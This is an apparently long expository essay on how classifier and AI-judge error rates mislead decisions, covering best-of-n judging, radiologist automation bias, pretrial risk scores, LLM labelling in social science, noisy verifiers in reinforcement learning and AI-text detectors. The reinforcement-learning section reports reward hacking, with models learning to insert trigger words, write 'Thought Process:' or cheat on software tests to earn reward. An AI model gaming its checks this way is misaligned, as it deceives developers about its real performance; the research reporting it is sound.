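Some decisions involve choosing between items instead of flagging them. In best-of-*n* selection, a language model writes several answers to one prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts with four answers each and GPT-5 as the judge. Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which Landesberg says many teams would accept. Yet choosing by the judge's scores achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

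Most of the agreement between the judge's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to good answers from every model and others to poor ones, and these differences accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A judge can get a respectable correlation by recognising easy prompts, but this doesn't help it choose between four answers to the same prompt. Among such answers, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt got the same score about two-thirds of the time.

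Landesberg then asked the judge to compare two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, this raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, although 500 of the pairs were easy because one answer was deliberately bad. However, in a stricter test that used four answers and accounted for the computation used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

Landesberg repeated the original test with five judges on 500 prompts:

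| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In this table, the ordinary correlation ranks the five judges in the order of their results, while the correlation within a prompt, which Landesberg recommends as the more useful measure, swaps two of them. Five judges are too few to show which measure is better, but a team that only wanted to pick the best judge could have used the ordinary correlation. It would have misled them only about how much that judge improved the answers.

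That second mistake is easy to make, because the headline score depends heavily on which answers the test includes. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling good answers apart.

### The person who receives the flag

Which classifier is better may depend on whether a person checks each flag. Suppose reviewers look at all 590 of system Y's flags, reject 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly reject 10% of the correct flags. The final decisions then include 99 false alarms, the same number as from X alone, and 14 or 15 misses instead of X's 20. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, Y with reviewers is better than X alone, however harmful a miss is. If the reviewers approve every flag, the final decisions contain the same errors as Y alone.

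Experiments with medical images show that reviewers can trust a classifier too much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's findings and once without. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so the differences between groups could partly be differences between individuals.

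In a larger experiment, experience protected readers less. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so these figures measure how far people will follow bad advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

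People can be misled by wrong advice and still do better overall. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of X-ray images before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall was 9.6. If those effects stayed the same with other AI systems, the students would benefit from any system that was right more than about 42% of the time. A hospital that measured only how often people accepted wrong advice could reject a system that improved their diagnoses.

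Other reviewers reject advice that they should accept. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to decide whether written statements about events such as car accidents were true. Each person saw ten statements with verdicts from a fictitious AI, and learned that its accuracy was either 54% or 89%. People followed the more accurate AI more closely. But the more confident a verdict was, the more they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that the writer had lied. Their input either made the AI's results worse or had no effect. Loconte and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who could overrule or adjust a classifier's verdicts lowered the accuracy from 69% to chance.

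Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their ability to spot lies, assume that others are honest, and dislike accusing anyone. Assuming honesty is sensible in everyday life, where lies are uncommon, but half of the statements in the study were meant to be false. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so trained investigators might respond differently.

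How a system presents its flags may matter as much as the reader's skill. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026) built a system for cases in which a debt collector asks a court to rule against someone who hasn't responded. It checks whether the case meets seven legal requirements and highlights the passages that support each answer. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the system were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. Quicker checking of the evidence is a plausible reason, but the study compared the whole system with no help, so it can't isolate the effect of the highlighting.

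Worledge and colleagues call their test conservative because the students had more time than court staff, who spend about four minutes on each case. Busy staff have more to gain from a faster process, but they might skip the highlighted passages and accept the answer.

Platforms sometimes have too few moderators to review the posts a classifier flags. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system that ranks posts by how hateful they seem and how much attention they attract, then sends the highest-ranked ones to moderators. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to German hate speech, but Arabic hate speech required at least ten times as many. These numbers are meant to be upper limits. A platform with too few moderators could reduce harm more by hiring moderators than by improving its classifier.

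### Judges and pretrial risk scores

In many US courts, a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial sees a score for the risk that the defendant will commit another offence or fail to appear. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) estimated both the score's errors and the judges' errors, using 1,990 records from Prince William County, Virginia, from 2016 to 2019. The risk tool recommended detaining 13.0% of the defendants, but judges detained 52.2%.

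The records don't include what the defendants did afterwards, so the model treats the true outcome as unknown. It predicts each person's chance of offending or failing to appear from their previous failures to appear, employment, drug history and arrests for violence. It predicts the tool's recommendation from the true outcome and the person's race, and the judge's decision from the outcome, the recommendation and race. An algorithm searches for the parameter values that make the recorded recommendations and decisions most likely, assuming that both are right more than half the time on average.

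| Model-based estimate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention, among those who would offend or fail to appear | 86.0% | 49.3% |
| Judge detains, among those who would offend or fail to appear | 88.8% | 76.8% |
| Judge detains, among those who would do neither | 51.4% | 39.7% |

The tool's estimated false-positive rate was 0.4%, which would mean about seven wrong recommendations to detain. By the same estimates, judges wrongly detained between 650 and 840 people. A report on the tool's false alarms alone would have left out nearly all the wrongful detentions.

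These estimates depend heavily on the model. The model predicts the true outcome from much of the same information the tool uses, such as employment and drug use, so it may make the tool look more accurate than it is. Following up the defendants would partly check the estimates, but nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

A randomised trial can test whether the scores help. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in which a judge received a risk tool's recommendations in randomly selected cases. The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the tool or a language model would have made them worse. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial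 and sentencing decisions. A court could therefore buy a more accurate tool and see little change in who goes to jail.

### Decisions need true labels too

Measuring decisions still requires deciding which answers are correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people labelled medical images with help from an AI. They accepted a wrong answer from the AI in 15.6% of trials when judged by the original labels, but in 7.8% when judged by an independent radiologist standard. Leaving out 23 ambiguous images accounted for part of the drop, lowering the rate to 11.4%, and the new labels accounted for the rest.

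The most common kind of mistake also depended on how the researchers classified one borderline grade of image. If they counted it as healthy, people made 354 mistakes, 247 of them by accepting a false alarm. If they counted it as diseased, people made 533 mistakes, all by accepting a miss. A hospital could conclude from the same decisions either that its staff were too ready to see disease or that they were too ready to overlook it.

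The rate at which reviewers accept flags can be just as misleading. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a company whose reviewers check AI-made video advertisements with the help of AI judges. The reviewers accepted 75% of one judge's flags about how products looked, but when people labelled a second set of scenes without seeing the flags, only 46% of the judge's flags were right. This gap may reflect a difference between the two sets of scenes rather than too much trust in the judge. The judge flagged 70% of the scenes in the first set and 47% in the second, so the first set probably had more faulty scenes. If the judge's error rates were the same in both, about 80% or more of its flags in the first set would have been right, and the reviewers would not have been too trusting.

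### Who decides what a mistake costs

The main objection to this view is that people disagree about how bad each kind of error is. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the balance between the two as typically subjective and different for each doctor and patient. Official guidance also changes. Flores and colleagues note that doctors have used a cancer risk of 1.66% as the threshold for prescribing tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, that other sources use 2%, and that a US expert panel now recommends 3%. Under the cost rule, a 1.66% threshold implies that a missed case is about 59 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, while a 3% threshold implies that it is about 32 times as bad.

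Flores and colleagues respond by averaging the cost over only the range of thresholds that people defend. One of their breast-cancer models did much worse than the others on the Brier score, which averages over all possible thresholds (0.0415 against 0.0263, where lower is better). For thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, though, its average cost was 18% lower than any other model's. A hospital could choose this model without settling on one threshold, but somebody would still have to choose the range.

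That choice is harder when the people who pay for the two kinds of mistake are different. A platform can count a wrongful ban as a few minutes of a moderator's time, while the banned person may lose years of messages and photographs. If the platform publishes only the net benefit at the costs it chose, nobody else can redo the calculation. With the false-positive rate *f*, the miss rate *m* and the prevalence *p*, anyone can work out the average cost per item using their own values:

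$$\text{cost per item} = (1-p)\,f\,C_{FP} + p\,m\,C_{FN}$$

A free-speech group that thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm would judge system X's errors to be as bad as 299 false alarms in total, and system Y's as bad as 545. A child-safety group that thinks a miss is 50 times as bad would get 1,099 for X and 745 for Y. The first group would prefer X and the second would prefer Y, but both could use the same published rates. If reviewers check the flags, the groups would also need to know how often reviewers approve correct flags and how often they approve false ones.

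## Whether errors cancel out or build up in later tasks

Someone who works with millions of labels may expect the mistakes in them to average out. In a simple count, the mistakes cancel only if false alarms and misses are equally common. With a false-positive rate *f*, a miss rate *m* and a prevalence *p*, that happens when:

$$(1-p)\,f = p\,m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p = \frac{f}{f+m}$$

The message classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and misses 10% of harmful ones, so these errors cancel out in its count of harmful messages only when a third of all messages are harmful. When only 1% are harmful, its count is almost six times the true number. Classifying a billion messages instead of 10,000 makes that ratio vary less by chance but doesn't reduce it.

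### How errors change a comparison

Errors don't fully cancel out in a comparison between two groups, even when the classifier has the same error rates in both. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by recall minus the false-positive rate. One AI judge shrank a 20-point gap between two systems to 12 points this way. The ratio between the groups can be distorted much more than the difference. Suppose 1% of messages on one platform are harmful and 2% on another. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 5.85% and 6.7%. The gap shrinks only from 1 point to 0.85, but a rate that is twice as high now looks only about 15% higher.

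Labelling more answers helps with this kind of error. Detecting the 12-point gap in the judge's labels as reliably as the true gap takes about 2.7 times as many answers, which is easy when a machine does the labelling. The researcher can then tell the direction of the gap, but the estimate of its size is still wrong.

According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a paper on disagreement among language models, the errors in machine labels must average zero at every combination of the explanatory variables for a regression on those labels to be unbiased. If two groups have different shares of positive cases, a classifier with fixed error rates can't meet this condition in both, because its false positives and false negatives cancel out at only one share.

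Classifier errors do more damage when their rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose 10% of the texts in each of two groups are toxic, and a classifier catches 80% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts in the first group and 6% in the second, it will label 9.8% of the first group and 13.4% of the second as toxic. With 100 texts in each group, this gap of 3.6 points could easily be chance. More data only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 10,000 texts in each group, the gap is about eight standard errors wide, and any ordinary test would find a difference that doesn't exist. Even if the first group were more toxic, at 12%, the classifier would label 11.4% of its texts as toxic, so it would still appear less toxic than the second.

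This classifier would be about 94% accurate. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even 95% accuracy allows "arbitrary bias" if the errors are related to the variables under study. That slightly overstates the risk. If 5% of labels are wrong and the two groups are the same size, the errors can change the difference between them by at most 10 percentage points. But if one group makes up only 5% of the data, all the errors could fall in that group, and its measured share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

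*Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* gives a real example of a correlation created entirely by classification errors. Human coders and two programs, LENA and VTC, labelled the speakers in 6,638 fifteen-second clips from recorders worn by young children. In the human labels, how often the child wearing the recorder made a sound was uncorrelated with how often other children did (−0.01). The correlation was 0.07 in LENA's labels and 0.39 in VTC's, both highly significant. The programs sometimes mistake the child wearing the recorder for another child, or the reverse, so one talkative child can raise both counts. VTC's correlation was much further from the one in the human labels than LENA's was, even though VTC is slightly more accurate overall.

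The same kind of confusion could distort a study of siblings. If a program mistakes a brother's voice for an adult's, children with brothers will seem to hear more adult speech. The researchers tried to undo such effects with a model that describes how families speak and what errors each program makes. They fitted it to 1,401 recordings of about eight hours each, using about 28 hours of human-labelled audio to identify the programs' errors. They concluded that this recalibration can work well but isn't foolproof.

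### Totals from hard labels

A classifier with perfectly accurate probabilities can still produce a wrong total if it gives each person the most likely label. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 30% chance of belonging to a group. About 300 of them do, and adding up the probabilities gives 300. Counting the labels gives zero, because each person is more likely not to belong.

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, found this effect in a file of US voters from the company TargetSmart, which campaigns and academics use widely. For each voter, the file has a probability for each of five racial or ethnic groups and a single label, which is essentially the likeliest group. In North Carolina, the researchers could compare the labels with what 6.4 million voters had stated on their registration forms. The labels counted 28.2% fewer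 Black voters than had identified themselves as Black. (The abstract says "28.2% points", but the body of the paper describes a relative shortfall.)

Out of every 1,000 Black voters, 282 are missing from the count. Probabilities that were too low account for 163 of them, and turning the probabilities into labels accounts for the other 119. A researcher who kept the probabilities would have avoided only the second loss. In 48 of the 50 states, the labels gave fewer voters of colour than the probabilities implied.

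Labelling only the people whose most likely group has a probability of at least 80% is a common precaution, but it made the skew worse and left many voters without a label. Drawing each label at random according to the probabilities gives the right totals on average but makes more individual mistakes. In the example with 1,000 people, accuracy would fall from 70% to 58%. Dong and colleagues propose choosing all the labels together, so that the totals match the probabilities while as many individual labels as possible stay right. This removed the bias that labelling had introduced, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The loss is small because real voters' probabilities differ, so the method can change the labels of people who were almost as likely to belong to another group, whereas everyone in the example has the same 30% probability of belonging to the other group.

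### Conclusions from language models' labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from 21 social-science datasets, using several prompts for each task. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a category is more common in one set of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

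For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same regression with the human labels and with a model's labels. They counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if only one of the two regressions showed a statistically significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families.

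| Labels from | Wrong conclusions | Finds a difference that the human labels don't show | Misses a difference | Reverses a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33.2% | 26.8% | 34.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.6% | 30.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random choice | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

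The first column gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and those where they don't. By this measure, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest ones about half the time, which is hardly better than labelling at random.

The false findings are the strongest evidence that errors don't cancel out. Random labels favour neither group, so they produced false findings in only 8% of cases, not far above the 5% that the significance test allows. Each of the 18 models produced them in more than 25% of cases, and GPT-4o did no better than a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Larger models led to far fewer missed or reversed differences than smaller ones, but to almost as many false findings. On several tasks, the models also led to more wrong conclusions than random errors would have at the same level of performance.

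Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the difference was usually wrong. GPT-4o's estimates were off by about 40% on average, and only 2.7% of them came within 10% of the value from the human labels.

Baumann and colleagues then looked for what predicts a wrong conclusion. Together, the factors they analysed explained only 15.4% of the variance. Of that explained variance, the task contributed 20.8%, the wording of the prompt almost nothing, and labelling performance 7.7%, or about 1.2% of the total variance. They measured performance by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. These figures are low partly because a single yes-or-no outcome is hard to predict from any factor. Performance still matters, since the risk of a wrong conclusion fell from 50% with the worst model to 31% with the best. But a high F1 doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On one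 task about essays, a model and prompt with an F1 of 93% led to wrong conclusions half the time.

The study's definition of a wrong conclusion is strict. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.051 and the model's labels give 0.049, this counts as a false finding, although the two results are practically the same. The rate of false findings reached almost 70% close to the 0.05 threshold. Labels from a second team of human coders would also sometimes give a result on the other side of the threshold, and none of the study's baselines measures how often. Still, errors remained common far from the threshold, and the results were largely stable when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the human labels. The researchers had also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which should have made the tasks easier for the models.

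A dishonest researcher could easily get a false positive by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try.

#### What human labels can repair

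The study also tested 21 remedies, all of which require people to label some of the texts. The remedies differ in how researchers choose those texts, whether they also use the model's labels, whether they correct for the model's errors, and how they pick the model.

Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones did little to reduce false findings, which remained at 30% to 38%. Two correction methods, the design-based method of Egami and colleagues and Confidence-Driven Inference, reduced them sharply. Confidence-Driven Inference has people label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong, then adjusts for that selection. With only 100 human labels, it kept false findings at about 5%. But the corrections raised the share of real differences that researchers would miss by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. A valid interval from 100 human labels is often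 too wide to show a difference that thousands of labels would reveal.

Discarding the model's labels and using only human ones worked surprisingly well. With 100 human labels, the rate of false findings was about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a language model. This seems to conflict with the result for the bills from Congress, where the design-based method was more precise than human labels alone. The results probably differ because correction helps when a classifier is accurate, and on some of the 37 tasks the average F1 was only about 0.2. When there were very few human labels, using a strong model's labels still reduced the overall risk.

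The choice of remedy depends on whether a false finding or a missed effect would be worse. A team announcing a new discovery should prefer human labels or a corrected estimate. A team mainly worried about missing a real effect may accept uncorrected labels, as Baumann and colleagues suggest for replication studies, but it should then expect many false findings.

#### Newer models

All 18 models are now well behind the best available, and the study doesn't seem to have been repeated with newer ones. The closest evidence is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated the labelling from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three PhD students and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. Most of the disagreements were over texts that the students also disagreed about, and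 clearer instructions reduced disagreement among both people and capable models.

So the 31% may well be too high for today's models. But agreement on individual texts can't show whether it is, because a few errors concentrated in one group are enough to create a difference between groups. *Benchmark Illusion* also reports that frontier models persistently disagree with one another, and that the choice of model can change a study's results. If two good models lead to different conclusions, at least one must be making errors that don't cancel.

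### Chains of steps

Many systems pass the output of one automated step to the next. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right falls quickly:

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%, \qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

This calculation is sensitive to the assumption that errors are independent. A chain of ten steps gets everything right for 95% of items if every step gets the same difficult items wrong, but for only 50% if no item causes more than one error.

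Shared errors make a chain of decisions more reliable but a majority vote less reliable. If three labellers are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 99.3% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 95% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites one that found nine leading AI judges to be worth only about two independent votes.

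Correcting errors also reduces how much they build up. If a later check fixes 80% of the errors at each step, the error rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and all ten steps end up right about 90% of the time.

The calculation also leaves out the many cases where the final result is right despite a mistake. *CoCoReviewBench* provides some of the few measurements of this. In one of its chains, a language model sorts reviewers' comments on scientific papers into categories, and another then decides who was right when the paper's authors disputed a comment. PhD students checked the results for 50 papers. Weighted by comment length, the final decision was wrong 47.5% of the time after flawed sorting, 16 percentage points more than after correct sorting.

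That large penalty is weaker evidence that errors build up than it seems, because the sorting was right for 89% of the text and only 15.7% of the final errors came after a flawed sort. Perfect sorting would have reduced the final error rate from 33.2% to 31.4% at best, so improving it would have been mostly wasted effort. Nearly all the errors came from the last step. The chain also did better than the multiplication rule predicts. Both steps were right for about 61% of the text, but the final decision was right for 67%, because more than half of the wrongly sorted text still got the right final decision.

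The second chain has an extra step that groups comments on the same topic. In this chain, 3.2% of final errors came after a flawed step, but the sample contained only two such cases, so this figure is weak evidence.

Sorting errors may not have caused even the 16-point penalty. The final decisions were all right for 48% of the papers and all wrong for 18%. Only 12% of the papers had between 40% and 60% of their final decisions right. Some papers are probably hard, and a hard paper can lead to errors at both steps even if the first error doesn't cause the second.

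### Training on another system's labels

Errors can build up more when labels are used to train another model, because that model can learn the errors. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each problem and an automatic checker marks them right or wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to give the answers that scored above the average for that group of answers. The checker may be a program that compares an answer with a reference, a set of software tests, or another language model.

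Suppose the checker errs at random. Right answers earn an average reward equal to its recall, *r*, and wrong answers earn its false-positive rate, *f*, so the advantage of being right is *J* = *r* − *f*. This is the same factor that shrinks a difference between groups. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share of wrong answers, *w*, changes over time:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

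Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, wrong answers disappear, and a poor checker only slows this. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues confirmed that the direction changes at zero by training a small Qwen model to write Python code.

In practice, slower learning can mean a worse model, because developers stop training at some point. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of these experiments, a model trained with a perfect checker scored 20.8. With *J* = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were misses and 14.6 when most were false alarms.

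#### Evidence that training tolerates errors

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. With all the rewards correct, it reached 75.9%. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though *J* was still 0.4.

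In another experiment, a Qwen mathematics model trained with random rewards gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The gain probably depended more on the model and the test than on the training, since Llama models improved little or got worse. When researchers showed the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The Qwen model had apparently seen many of the problems before, though researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this explains.

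#### Evidence that errors do harm

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that a model can learn from wrong answers alone. At least 16% of the "wrong" answers were actually right, so the evidence that label errors are harmless had depended on mislabelled data. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases a checker had marked right answers wrong because they were in a different format.

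After removing these answers, Zhu and Kang trained the same Qwen mathematics model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When only 10% of the labels were wrong, the average loss was about 1.5 points, which is small for an effect described as "destructive".

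They also tested real mistakes in a dataset for translating ordinary questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Differences in the kind of error explain most of the conflict between the two sides. Randomly reversed rewards don't push training in any particular direction. The wrong labels in Zhu and Kang's study, however, were a model's own wrong answers, so training rewarded the model for mistakes it already tended to make.

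The same distinction limits how a developer can use a checker's error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses those rates to correct the training signal. Gupta and Joshi report that one version of the method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers had added formatting errors, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. The correction didn't help with Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, even with the true error rates, because it assumes that all right answers are equally likely to fail the check and all wrong answers are equally likely to pass it.

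#### Errors that a model can learn to cause

The worst results come from false alarms that the model can trigger on purpose. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker wrongly rewarded arithmetic answers containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm, because it brought too little reward.

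This also happens with checkers that nobody has sabotaged. One AI judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and a model trained against it ended up writing just "Thought Process:" in 94% of its answers. By contrast, incomplete software tests that accepted some wrong programs raised a model's training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed its accuracy on new problems. The model never learned to exploit those tests. A developer choosing a checker therefore needs to know which wrong answers it accepts as well as how many.

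Bad examples can also pass from one model to another. In one experiment, six models were first trained on worked solutions, of which only 1.2% involved cheating on the software tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

Some models produce their own training labels by treating their majority answer to a problem as correct. Errors in these labels mostly cancel out at first. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong majority answer and so correctly earns no reward. Training then makes the model's answers more alike, so more wrong answers match the majority and earn a reward. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. The reward kept rising during that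 time, so the problem wasn't visible from the reward alone.

Gupta and Joshi caution that this evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several of the main results come from a single training run.

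## Whether error rates measured in testing hold in use

A published error rate describes one version of a classifier on one set of items. Buyers treat it as a forecast for untested items, as do researchers who use it to correct their counts. Four things can change between the test and everyday use: how common the target is, what kind of items arrive, which groups they come from, and the threshold or policy that determines what counts as a hit.

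| What changes | What stops being reliable | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Precision, accuracy and uncorrected counts | Both error rates and the AUC |
| Kind of input | Both error rates, the AUC and anything calculated from them | Nothing, until somebody labels new items |
| Mix of groups or languages | Overall error rates | Error rates for each group |
| Threshold | Both error rates | The AUC and the full curve |
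| Policy | Every measure, because the true labels change | Results for rules that stayed the same |

All of these changes affect AI-text detectors, which are meant to distinguish AI-written text from human writing. Their false alarms can lead a university to accuse an honest student of cheating.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If AI wrote 30% of a university's essays, 97% of the flags are right. If a new rule cuts that share to 2%, only 65% are right, although both error rates are the same as before.

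The new rule would probably also change the kind of AI text students hand in. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. It gave three leading language models five passages by an author and had each model write a new piece in that author's style. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a plain prompt of a few words.

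| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, plain prompt (of 297) | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI passages missed, imitated style (of 297) | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitated scientific writing missed (of 99) | 25% | 24% | 29% |

If half of the AI-written essays came from plain prompts and half from imitation, Pangram would miss about 5% of them. If the rule then deterred only the students who used plain prompts, Pangram's miss rate would double to 10%.

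False-positive rates also depend on what people submit. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the short stories (16 of its 19 false alarms) but only 1% of the blog posts and scientific papers. Pangram and GPTZero had no false alarms on 495 passages, which by the 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on their rates at about 0.6%. But the passages came from only 99 writers, and if a detector tends to give the same result for all of one writer's passages, the limit is closer to 3%. The writers were also established authors, and the rates may be quite different for students' essays.

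HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a commentary from a British higher-education think tank, concludes that AI detectors have no universal accuracy figure. It cites a study that found no false positives in 160 genuine student assignments. That result is still compatible with a false positive rate of almost 2%, or nearly 200 false accusations for every 10,000 honest essays.

### Workado's 98% claim

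Until mid-2024, Workado, an Arizona company, advertised that its AI Content Detector was 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case over the claim in April 2025, and Workado settled. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, explains where the figure came from.

Students in Norway had trained the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it was 98.3% accurate on academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other plain writing, and Workado advertised the detector for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, none of which the students had used in training. Workado didn't run its own tests, but the students had published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and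 the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC then blurred the same distinction. Its April announcement gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose text, when 53.2% is its recall, the share of AI-written texts it caught. An official also called the product no better than a coin toss. If half of the test texts were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the model correctly recognised about 96% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag half of them. The comparison with a coin toss is fair only for customers who check only AI-written text, which is the case described in the complaint.

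The FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the order requires the company to have evidence for its claims that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The company must also post a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim. Timeliness matters because new language models can make an old test obsolete. But the FTC's summary doesn't mention any requirement to publish a false-positive rate or a miss rate, so a single accuracy figure from a recent test on the right kind of text would apparently be enough.

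Detectors can also fail when the change is less obvious than the one from abstracts to advertisements. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested detectors on Czech text. Plagramme, a commercial product, missed 4% of the texts written by GPT-4o but 35% of those written by Llama 3.1 405B from the same kind of prompt. The researchers also trained a simple detector of their own. It wrongly flagged 1% of human texts like those in its training data, but 80% of thesis abstracts that students had written before ChatGPT existed.

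### Non-native writers

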